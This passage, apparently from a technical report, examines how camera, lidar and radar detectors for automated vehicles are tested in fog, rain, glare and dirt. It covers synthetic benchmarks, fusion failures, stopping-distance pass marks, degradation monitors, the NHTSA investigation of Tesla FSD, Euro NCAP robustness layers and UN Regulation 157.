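| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 59% |

The poor result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The fog result is more worrying, because computed fog predicts the ranking of detectors in real fog only slightly better than chance, and less well than pictures of frost laid over the image.

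Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that computed corruptions are a reliable proxy. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further and uses the same kind of comparison to argue against the effort of recording real conditions. The results support a more modest use, which is to rule out the weakest models in a large set. A set that ranges from old, weak models to new, strong ones will produce a high correlation even if the order among the best few is wrong, and a buyer usually chooses among the best few. A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores themselves match. If every model scored 20 points lower in real fog than in computed fog, the correlation would stay the same, but a pass mark set on the computed images would be far too lenient.

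There is less evidence for detectors. The three training schemes from the table of relative scores allow a rough comparison, although Michaelis and colleagues trained new detectors for each dataset. Training on both ordinary and stylised images gave the best AP on all the altered datasets and in real rain, snow and at night. The detector trained only on stylised images scored higher than the one trained only on ordinary images on altered Cityscapes images (14.7 against 12.2), but lower in all three real conditions.

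A sharper test keeps the detector fixed and changes what happens to the image beforehand. Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, passed foggy images through programs that remove fog, then gave the results to the same YOLO detector. They did this with Foggy Cityscapes at its middle density and with real fog from ACDC. These are some of the mAP scores:

| Treatment before detection | Computed fog | Real fog |
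|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 37.32 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on this computed fog | 25.57 | 35.63 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on other outdoor images | 23.79 | 38.04 |
| CLAHE, a filter that raises local contrast | 23.83 | 37.73 |
| Dark-channel filter | 23.69 | 35.08 |
| Dark-channel filter, then MITNet | 23.58 | 6.51 |
| Flux, an image editor with a detailed prompt | 23.76 | 37.78 |

The detector scores 25.60 on the clear originals of the synthetic images, so the specially trained DehazeFormer recovered almost all of the score lost to synthetic fog, but it made detection worse in real fog. Across the full published table, 27 treatments improved the score in synthetic fog, and only six of those also improved it in real fog. Applying a dark-channel filter and then the restoration network MITNet raised the score slightly on synthetic images but almost eliminated detection in real fog.

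The fog in Foggy Cityscapes obscures distant objects more than near ones, so Aryashad and colleagues can't be quite right when they suggest that the trained program adapted to fog that ignores distance. But the fog's density is the same throughout the scene, while real fog is patchy, so the program may still have learned a regularity that real fog lacks.

The six treatments that helped in both cases gained at most 0.7 points in real fog. The ACDC validation set holds only about 100 foggy images, so gains that small may be chance. Slow processing is also an obstacle. On an older graphics card, DehazeFormer needed 1.25 seconds per image, during which the van travels 17 metres at 50 km/h. The contrast filter took 0.055 seconds, and the image editors took more than 30 seconds.

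A computed image that looks more realistic is not necessarily a better test. In Agnihotri's comparison, the computed snow that best predicted real performance looks quite unlike real snow to a person. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes fog that people overwhelmingly judged more realistic, but training on it brought no statistically significant gain in detection. The paper attributes this to people judging colour and overall consistency, while detectors depend on features that help them recognise particular objects.

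The van's tester can check computed weather on a small scale before relying on it. The tester records one route in clear air and again in fog of measured visibility, then adds computed fog of the same visibility to the clear recording. The candidate detectors run on both the real and the computed fog. The reference positions have to come from surveyed objects, such as parked cars and dummies. If a detector misses the same objects at the same distances in both versions, the computed fog is good enough for that range of visibility.

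### What a simulator has to reproduce

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association applies the same idea to simulators in an annex to its framework. The simulator has to reproduce the sensor in ideal conditions before it reproduces the disturbance. To check the ideal case, the tester compares real and simulated data for the sensor itself, its signal's path through the air, and the way objects reflect the signal. The tester then compares real and simulated data in simple traffic, with a vehicle to follow or one that changes lane. For cameras, the reported distance and size of a vehicle have to agree within 5 per cent and its speed within 10 per cent.

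The order matters because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the real camera recognises a car at 100 metres in clear air and 50 metres in fog, while the simulated camera recognises it at 120 and 50 metres. The simulated camera is too good and the simulated fog is too dense, but a test in fog alone would show perfect agreement. In thinner fog, the two errors will no longer cancel out.

For the second part, the tester adds the disturbance to both the real and the simulated scene. These are some of the tolerances:

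| Sensor and disturbance | What has to agree | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, opaque dirt on the windscreen | Pixel values; position of the dirt's edge | 2%; 2 pixels |
| Camera, fog or spray | Contrast; distance at which it recognises a vehicle | 5%; 5% |
| Lidar, weakened signal | Number of points on the object | 20% |
| Lidar, stray light from sunlit surfaces | Strength of the echo; average distance error | 20%; 5% of the distance |
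| Radar, reflections from the road | Received power, up to 50 metres | 3 decibels |
| Radar, lorry beside a motorcycle | Ratio of the two echoes | 5% |

In the last case, the lorry's echo also has to hide the motorcycle's in both versions when the two drive side by side. This is a good test because the simulator has to reproduce a failure as well as a number.

The association says that its values are not definitive, and some are loose. The three-decibel tolerance is a factor of two in power. Since a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a simulator at the edge of this tolerance could overstate the radar's maximum range by about 19 per cent. Even the 5 per cent tolerance for a camera's recognition distance matters. The van needs a detection range of 31 metres on a wet road, so the simulated range must be at least 32.6 metres for the tester to be confident that the real range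 is sufficient.

The camera tests with dirt have a more important gap. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association compares positions, speeds and sizes only in frames where the system has recognised the target, so a simulated detector that finds the vehicle in 95 per cent of frames could pass even if the real one finds it in 60 per cent. Using the simulator to estimate misses also requires comparing the miss rates at each distance. The tests require an opaque dirt sample, so a simulator can pass without reproducing the thin, light-scattering films that do so much harm in low sun.

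### Injecting sensor faults, and when fusion hurts

Once a simulator has passed these checks, testers can use it to cause a sensor fault at a chosen moment, which would be dangerous on a real road. This is called fault injection. They can blank the camera, freeze its last image, delete some of the lidar's beams, turn a sensor by a degree, or delay its data. Fault injection is most useful for detectors that fuse (combine) data from several sensors, because a small fault in one can spoil good data from another.

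Suppose the van turns a corner at 30 degrees per second and its camera images arrive a tenth of a second late. Each image is then 3 degrees out of line with the lidar, even though each sensor would pass a test by itself. The lidar points on a pedestrian 20 metres away fall about a metre to one side of her in the image, where there is only a wall.

Tests should also introduce faults in the middle of an approach. If the image freezes before the pedestrian appears, the camera never detects her. If it freezes after she appears, the camera keeps detecting her in the same part of the picture while the van drives closer, and the fused system may use the old position.

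Combining sensors usually helps because they have different weaknesses. In 2023, Dong and colleagues published a benchmark of 3D detectors with 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data. Detectors that used both sensors held up better than those that used one, and camera-only detectors were especially vulnerable. Robo3D, from the same year, tested lidar models with eight corruptions, including bad weather and sensor failures.

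But a fused detector can do worse than one of its sensors alone. A simple one might multiply the camera's confidence by 0.7 and the lidar's by 0.3, add the results, and report a pedestrian if the sum is at least 0.5.

| Situation | Camera | Lidar | Fused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | Found |
| Spray in front of the lidar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | Found |
| Mud on the camera | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | Missed |

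Fusion lets the van detect the pedestrian when there is spray in front of the lidar, but with mud on the camera the van misses her, although the lidar alone would have found her easily. Reversing the weights would create the same problem with the lidar. Real fused detectors combine thousands of features rather than two scores, but training can make them depend on one sensor in the same way. If the camera gives the clearest information in most training scenes, the detector learns to rely on it.

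Some developers blank out one sensor at random during training so that the detector learns to manage without it. A detector that copes with a dead camera may still fail with a dirty one, because a muddy or frozen image looks like a street and is harder to recognise as useless than a black one. BEVFusion performed worse on the artificially dirty nuScenes recordings, which shows that fusion does not cancel out the effect of dirt.

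For the van, the tester should run every degraded condition on the same data with both sensors, with the camera alone and with the lidar alone. The single-sensor runs need detectors trained for that sensor, because running a fused detector with an empty input is a different test. If the lidar detector finds 85 per cent of pedestrians while the fused one finds 60 per cent when the camera is muddy, fusion lowers the detection rate by 25 percentage points in that condition. Accepting a detection from either sensor would have detected the pedestrian in the table, but it also combines the false detections of both.

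### Retraining, thresholds and larger models

Training on altered images is the most common remedy, and its results depend on how the test is set up. When Michaelis and colleagues added stylised copies of the training images to the training set, the average score on corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while the score on clean images fell by only 0.1 points. None of the 15 corruptions used in the test were imitated in the stylised copies, so the gain did not come from training on those corruptions.

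The second experiment by Pettersen and Zhu is less convincing on this point. It tested cone detectors for an autonomous racing car, which the developers had trained on the same seven kinds of effect that the test applied. The average strength at first failure rose from 83.9 to 89.6 per cent. The result for sun flare improved most, from 65 to 92.5 per cent for the best version. In snow, the original detector reached 72.4 per cent and the best retrained version only 69.7. Further training, including some on natural images of bad conditions, brought no additional gain. A developer who retrains a detector for one condition therefore has to repeat the tests for the others.

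Lowering the confidence threshold in bad weather takes much less work. In the drone tests, snow and fog mostly pushed real objects below the threshold and created few false detections, which suggests that a lower threshold might recover some of them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines this idea using a separate threshold for each kind of weather, and reports the resulting increase in false detections. A lower threshold cannot recover an object that has left no trace in the image, and the vehicle has to know what the weather is to choose the right threshold.

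A threshold also works better when confidence matches accuracy, so that roughly 80 per cent of detections with a confidence of about 0.8 are correct. Mahin and colleagues found the smallest mismatch between the two in the YOLO detectors. But this measure covers only the objects a detector reports, so a detector can score very well even if it misses half the pedestrians.

Larger models generally start from a higher score, which is an advantage even if they lose as many points to the weather as smaller ones do. However, the constant loss of about 18 points comes from 2019 detectors and may not hold for models trained on vast collections of web images. Two such models were in the rain tests on the Virginia Smart Roads. GLIP had the longest range for cars on the rainy night, while Grounding DINO lost about two-thirds of its clear-day range.

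DETR came last on ACDC, which is consistent with the collapse of its relative, Deformable DETR, on the rainy night in Virginia. Grounding DINO also uses a transformer, but its range that night was almost eight times as long as Deformable DETR's. Faster R-CNN's clear win was on pictures with image-editing effects and one object each. These results don't justify choosing or ruling out a detector by its design, so the van's developer has to compare the actual candidates, trained as they will be sold, on recordings from the van's own sensors.

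## Setting the pass mark and testing whether the system notices that it cannot see

A detector doesn't have to see equally far in all weather, but the vehicle must never drive too fast for the distance at which the detector works. The pass mark therefore compares the reliable detection range with the stopping distance:

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)*

The delay runs from the first reliable detection to full braking. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a delay of 1.5 seconds travels 45 metres before it brakes. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres, so the detector needs a range of 120 metres. If fog cuts the range to 60 metres and the car keeps its speed, it has 15 metres left for braking and hits a stationary lorry at about 97 km/h. To stop within 60 metres, the car must drive no faster than about 19 metres per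 second (69 km/h).

| Reliable detection range | Highest speed, dry road (6 m/s²) | Highest speed, wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 108 km/h | 92 km/h |
| 90 m | 90 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 60 m | 69 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 38 km/h |

When the detection range falls below the stopping distance, the developer can fit sensors that detect farther, make the car slow down, or have it hand over to a driver. Handing over is the slowest remedy. If a driver who has been reading needs 10 seconds to take over, a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres before the driver has control. The car therefore has to request the handover well before the range falls that far, because if it first detects the lorry at 60 metres, the driver will not have time to take over.

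The ranges in the table are measured from the front bumper. Like the Perception Characteristics Distance, they are a safe guide only with a strict probability threshold.

### How many misses the pass mark can allow

The strictness of that threshold depends on how much harm the operator will accept. Suppose the delivery van meets 10 pedestrians an hour and one in a thousand steps into its path, so the van has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours. If the operator accepts at most one collision from a missed pedestrian in 100,000 hours, and every such miss causes a collision, the detector may miss at most 0.1 per cent of these pedestrians. The operator has to choose the figure of 100,000 hours, because no test can determine how much risk is acceptable, and should write it down before seeing any results.

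Low sun combined with a salty windscreen adds 0.1 percentage points to the van's average miss rate, which would use up this whole allowance. The developer can improve the detector, keep the van off the road in those conditions, or rely on a degradation monitor, which detects when a sensor or detector is impaired and then warns, slows the vehicle or stops it. If the monitor slows the van enough in 95 per cent of these encounters, and its failures are unrelated to the detector's, the combination adds 0.005 points.

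### Deciding when the monitor is right

To score a monitor, the tester needs an independent definition of "impaired". The system can be defined as impaired when its reliable detection range is shorter than the stopping distance at the current speed. This is better than a definition based on dirt on the cover, because a film that shortens the range to 35 metres is harmless at 30 km/h but dangerous at 80 km/h. The tester can measure the detection range with dummies at surveyed points every 10 metres along the track.

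| | Range long enough | Range too short |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | False alarm | Impairment caught |
| Monitor stays silent | Correct silence | Impairment missed |

The share of impairments a monitor catches means little without its false alarm rate at the same setting, because a monitor that raises an alarm all the time catches every impairment. Suppose the van drives for 1,000 hours and is impaired for 20 of them. A monitor that is active for 95 per cent of the impaired time and 2 per cent of the rest produces 19 hours of justified alarms and almost 20 hours of false ones. If the van stops whenever the alarm is active, false alarms will stop it for about half an hour per 25 hours of driving. The operator will want a less sensitive setting, which will miss more impairments. A mild response reduces this problem, because slowing by 10 km/h without need disrupts the service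 much less than stopping.

NHTSA is asking Tesla about this trade-off in its investigation of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for the counts in all four cells of such a table and the thresholds used to produce them. It also asks which updates since April 2023 reduced false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether they changed the rate of missed impairments. A buyer of any automated vehicle could ask the supplier the same questions.

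### Warning time

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. The useful measure is the time between the alarm and the moment the detection range drops below the stopping distance. A negative value means the vehicle was already driving too fast when the alarm came.

The time needed depends on how quickly the range shrinks. Suppose the motorway car enters thickening fog and its range falls from 120 metres by 5 metres every second. When the car slows, its stopping distance falls as well:

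*metres gained per second = (delay + speed / braking) × rate of slowing*

At 30 metres per second, the bracket is 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 seconds. The car can keep its stopping distance within the shrinking range by slowing at 5/6.5, or about 0.8 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely feel. But it has to start slowing as soon as the range falls to 120 metres, so a monitor that takes three seconds to confirm the fog has to start doing so at 135 metres.

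A dust cloud with a sharp edge is much harder to handle than fog that thickens slowly. If the car cannot see into the cloud, its range is the distance to the edge, which shrinks by 30 metres every second. The car then has to slow at about 4.6 metres per second squared from the start, which is close to emergency braking. Testing only with slow fog will therefore make the system look better than it is.

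In the same letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to split the delay into stages, which a tester can log in the same way:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises the poor visibility;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from the initial detection until the driver receives an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

The agency also asks for any braking or steering before the disengagement. The letter sets no time limits, so the tester has to derive them from the car's speed. If recognition takes four seconds and the alert another second, a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres before the driver learns of the problem.

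### Slow onset and shared failures

A monitor may detect a splash of mud but miss a film of salt that builds up over an afternoon. Suppose it compares the contrast in the picture with the contrast a minute earlier and raises an alarm after a 10 per cent drop. If the film reduces contrast by 1 per cent a minute, the monitor never raises the alarm, although only 55 per cent of the contrast remains after an hour. A monitor that compares the picture with the one at start-up would detect this film, but would miss a film that was already there at start-up. Tests therefore need to include impairments that appear suddenly, build up slowly or are present from the start.

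A monitor can also fail when it depends on the same data as the detector. If the detector reports no objects, a monitor that checks for low confidence scores has none to check, and an empty road produces the same output as a camera that cannot see. Comparing several detectors doesn't solve this, because they may all miss the same object, as five did in the real drive towards a partly hidden stop sign.

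Shared failures also mean that the combined risk can't be calculated from the two failure rates alone. In low sun with salt on the windscreen, the detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians, and the monitor stays silent in 5 per cent of encounters. If the two failures are independent, the van misses a pedestrian without an alarm in 1 per cent of encounters. If the same patterns of glare cause both, the figure can be as high as 5 per cent. Multiplying the two rates could therefore understate the risk by a factor of five, so the tester has to count the silent misses directly.

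The developer can reduce the dependence with checks that use other information. The van can compare the camera's detections with the lidar's, look for a fixed part of its own bodywork in the picture, or check how far away it first detects mapped road signs. If it usually detects a sign at 80 metres and today detects it at 40, something is wrong, whatever the cause. These checks fail if the sign is gone or if the salt covers both sensors, and the test should include such cases.

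A set of monitor tests for the van, on a wet road where it needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, could look like this:

| Test | Set-up | What the van has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | A sprayer fixed to the van throws mud on the camera's cover during an approach | Slow down in time to stop within the remaining range |
| Slow loss | The tester thickens a salt film in ten steps over two hours | React before the range falls below 31 metres |
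| Loss before the start | The film is on the cover when the tester switches the van on | Stay parked or limit its speed |
| Shared loss | The same film covers camera and lidar | React as early as it does when one sensor is dirty |
| Frozen picture | The camera keeps sending its last image | React before the van has travelled farther than its safety margin |
| Harmless change | Empty road, grey sky, tunnel, or mud in front of the sky | Drive on normally |
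| Partial recovery | The washer removes the lumps and leaves a film | Keep the lower speed until the range has recovered |

If the film shortens the range to 20 metres, for example, the van has to slow to 39 km/h. Slowing gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, takes about two seconds, so the alarm has to come at least that early. Monitors need the same sample sizes as detectors, so a claim that the monitor fails in fewer than 1 per cent of impairments requires 299 independent trials without a failure. One trial per row finds only gross faults, such as that of one car in the Virginia Tech tests, which took a quarter of an hour to report a blocked radar.

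### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) as a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

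The case soon focused on the degradation monitor. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed the monitor to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day.

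On 18 March 2026 the agency closed this preliminary evaluation, which had covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. NHTSA has to take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. In the document opening the analysis, NHTSA estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026. The agency counts nine crashes and lists six more incidents that may be related.

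In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's records included more crashes in similar surroundings where the system alerted the driver late or not at all. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both the detector and the monitor failed.

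An alert two seconds before impact does little good. A car travelling at 30 metres per second is then 60 metres from the obstacle, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking hits it at about 97 km/h, the same speed as the car in the fog. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. Testers should adopt a similar rule, because otherwise a system could improve its record by disengaging a second before each impact.

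Tesla told NHTSA that the updated monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA has concerns about the updated monitor as well as the original. In March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

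Published accounts give different injury figures. Malay Mail reports one fatal crash and two with injuries, while Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) gives one death and one injury. Both figures come from the same NHTSA table, which lists one fatal incident, one death, two "injury incidents" and one injury. The agency may have counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too. It is safest to say that the nine crashes caused one death and at least one injury.

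In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the feature.

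Electrek infers from the title "Radar Saves Us" that Tesla knew its cameras had a safety gap, but the document's contents are not public. The article also reports a counterargument from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He wrote in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision, and that ordinary radar made the combined result worse. Fusion can make results worse, as the muddy camera example showed. But in glare, fog and dust, a camera loses much of its signal and radar loses little, so Musk's argument is weakest for the crashes under investigation.

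Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment in March. Its answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the 24 to 23 September, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These eight include the answers on the crashes, the radar document, photon counting and the driver alerts. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, treats the investigation as ongoing. NHTSA had apparently neither closed it nor obtained a recall by December 2026.

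In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to selected customers. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) quotes release notes in which Tesla promises improved speed handling in "inclement weather". That change could help if the car slows in time, but it doesn't show whether the monitor detects glare or how early it warns.

The case is good evidence that a monitor on the road can fail in ordinary glare and dust. It does not give a failure rate, because NHTSA started from crashes and did not count how often the monitor warned in time. It also provides little evidence about rain, because NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness.

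### What Euro NCAP's robustness layers add

Until recently, car buyers had little way of knowing whether a good Euro NCAP score for automatic braking would hold on a wet night. Its 2026 protocol therefore adds "robustness layers" to the standard track tests. As Perez and colleagues explain, the manufacturer predicts a result for each combination of speed and impact position in the standard tests, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection on the track. The robustness layers then vary the conditions:

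| Layer | What changes |
|---|---|
| Target type and appearance | Other kinds of vehicle; different colours and shapes |
| Weather and contamination | Rain, fog, dirt, ice, humidity |
| Lighting and clutter | Darkness (1 lux), sun or headlight glare, signs and bystanders |
| Driver input | A person drives without a steering robot or speed control |
| Target movement | Small changes in speed, acceleration, starting position or heading |

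Perez and colleagues, whose team included people from the test company IDIADA and from Euro NCAP, measured what some of these layers do to sensors. They fitted a saloon car with one camera behind the windscreen and one long-range radar in the grille, both of types used in production cars, and had robots drive it towards dummy targets. Satellite positioning gave the true distance to within 2 centimetres. For each 10-metre range of distances, they calculated the share of each sensor's outputs that contained the target.

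Darkness did the most harm, making the camera detect the target much less often and make larger errors in the target's distance and speed. Turning the target vehicle to a different heading also reduced the camera's detections between 100 and 150 metres and increased its distance errors at shorter range. The radar's performance changed little. Its sideways error grew when the target had a different heading, and clutter and changes in the target's speed slightly affected its distance error.

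This agrees with the physics, but one camera and one radar cannot represent all products. The matching rule was also loose, because Perez and colleagues discarded a detection only if its position error exceeded both 5 metres and 15 per cent of the distance to the target. At 100 metres, a detection could therefore be up to 15 metres off and still count. A car could brake for many such detections, but a 15-metre error is larger than the 10 metres that the motorway car gains by slowing from 108 to about 102 km/h.

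The study's outlook is more optimistic than its results justify. Perez and colleagues suggest that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. That may be true for small changes in the target's speed, but it is hard to reconcile with a camera that performs much worse in the dark, unless the radar or a lower speed makes up for the loss. In the tests with a crossing car, usually neither sensor found the target early enough for a comparison, partly because both had a narrow forward view, which control software cannot correct.

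The study also leaves out rain, fog, dirt and ice, because manufacturers are to show performance in these conditions largely with data from public roads. Such data have the advantage of including real spray, dirt and people in wet coats, whereas track tests use dummies. Perez and colleagues left out the layer for target appearance because they could not be sure that sensors would still recognise an altered dummy as a person or car.

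What such data prove depends on what the manufacturer counts. The weather layer concerns whether the function is available. A log showing that automatic braking stayed switched on during 100,000 kilometres of rain would demonstrate availability, but not that the car would have braked for a pedestrian. If a car needs emergency braking once in 50,000 kilometres, that log contains about two real trials. A system that fails half the time would have a one in four chance of succeeding in both.

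Detection is easier to prove on the road than emergency braking, because every pedestrian on the pavement counts as an encounter. To be convincing, field data would still need an independent reference sensor, a measured rain rate or visibility, and one fixed software version. The manufacturer would also need to set the rule for selecting recordings before the drives. The data also has to include the number of encounters in each condition, because almost all of "10,000 encounters in rain" may have happened in drizzle.

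A good rating under these layers is therefore stronger evidence that a system can handle darkness and target movement than that it can handle a muddy lens. Euro NCAP also rates the complete car with a driver in it. The van's developer can use the layers as a checklist but cannot rely on the score.

### UN rules on automated driving

Approval rules can require something that a rating only rewards. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. Since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer has to declare how far ahead the system detects vehicles, and the regulation sets a minimum for each top speed:

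| Top speed | Minimum forward detection range | Stopping distance with a 1.5 s delay and 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 48 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 75 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 124 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 163 m |

A system that only just meets the minimum range at 130 km/h can stop for a stationary object on a dry road only if its delay is below about 1.1 seconds. On a wet road with braking at 4 metres per second squared, it would need 163 metres for braking alone. The regulation states that no system can reach the minimum range in all conditions, and requires a strategy for when the range falls short, such as a lower speed in bad weather.

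It also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its range and to compensate for them. The manufacturer can prevent the driver from switching the system on, return control to the driver, or reduce the speed. The system has to check itself, for instance by confirming after each start that it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range. This is a sensible test for a dirty cover because it measures the loss of range rather than the dirt, although it may take a while on an empty road. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the range below the minimum during the vehicle's life. In principle, this covers the scratched plates in the Virginia Tech study.

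If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins a controlled stop. It has to drive safely during that time, so in sudden fog it must slow down at once rather than wait for the driver.

The regulation does not set a rain rate, fog density or level of dirt at which the system must still work, or a maximum miss rate. The manufacturer describes its strategies and an approved test organisation assesses them. Two systems can therefore hold the same approval even if one slows when visibility falls to 200 metres and the other when it falls to 100 metres.

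Regulation No. 157 does not apply to the delivery van, which drives among pedestrians. The UN forum for vehicle rules had a broader regulation on automated driving systems on its agenda for June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough in its ODD. It also requires the system to recognise when the vehicle is about to leave the ODD. The van's developer would have to supply the rain limit, the detection range and the warning time, and defend each with test results.
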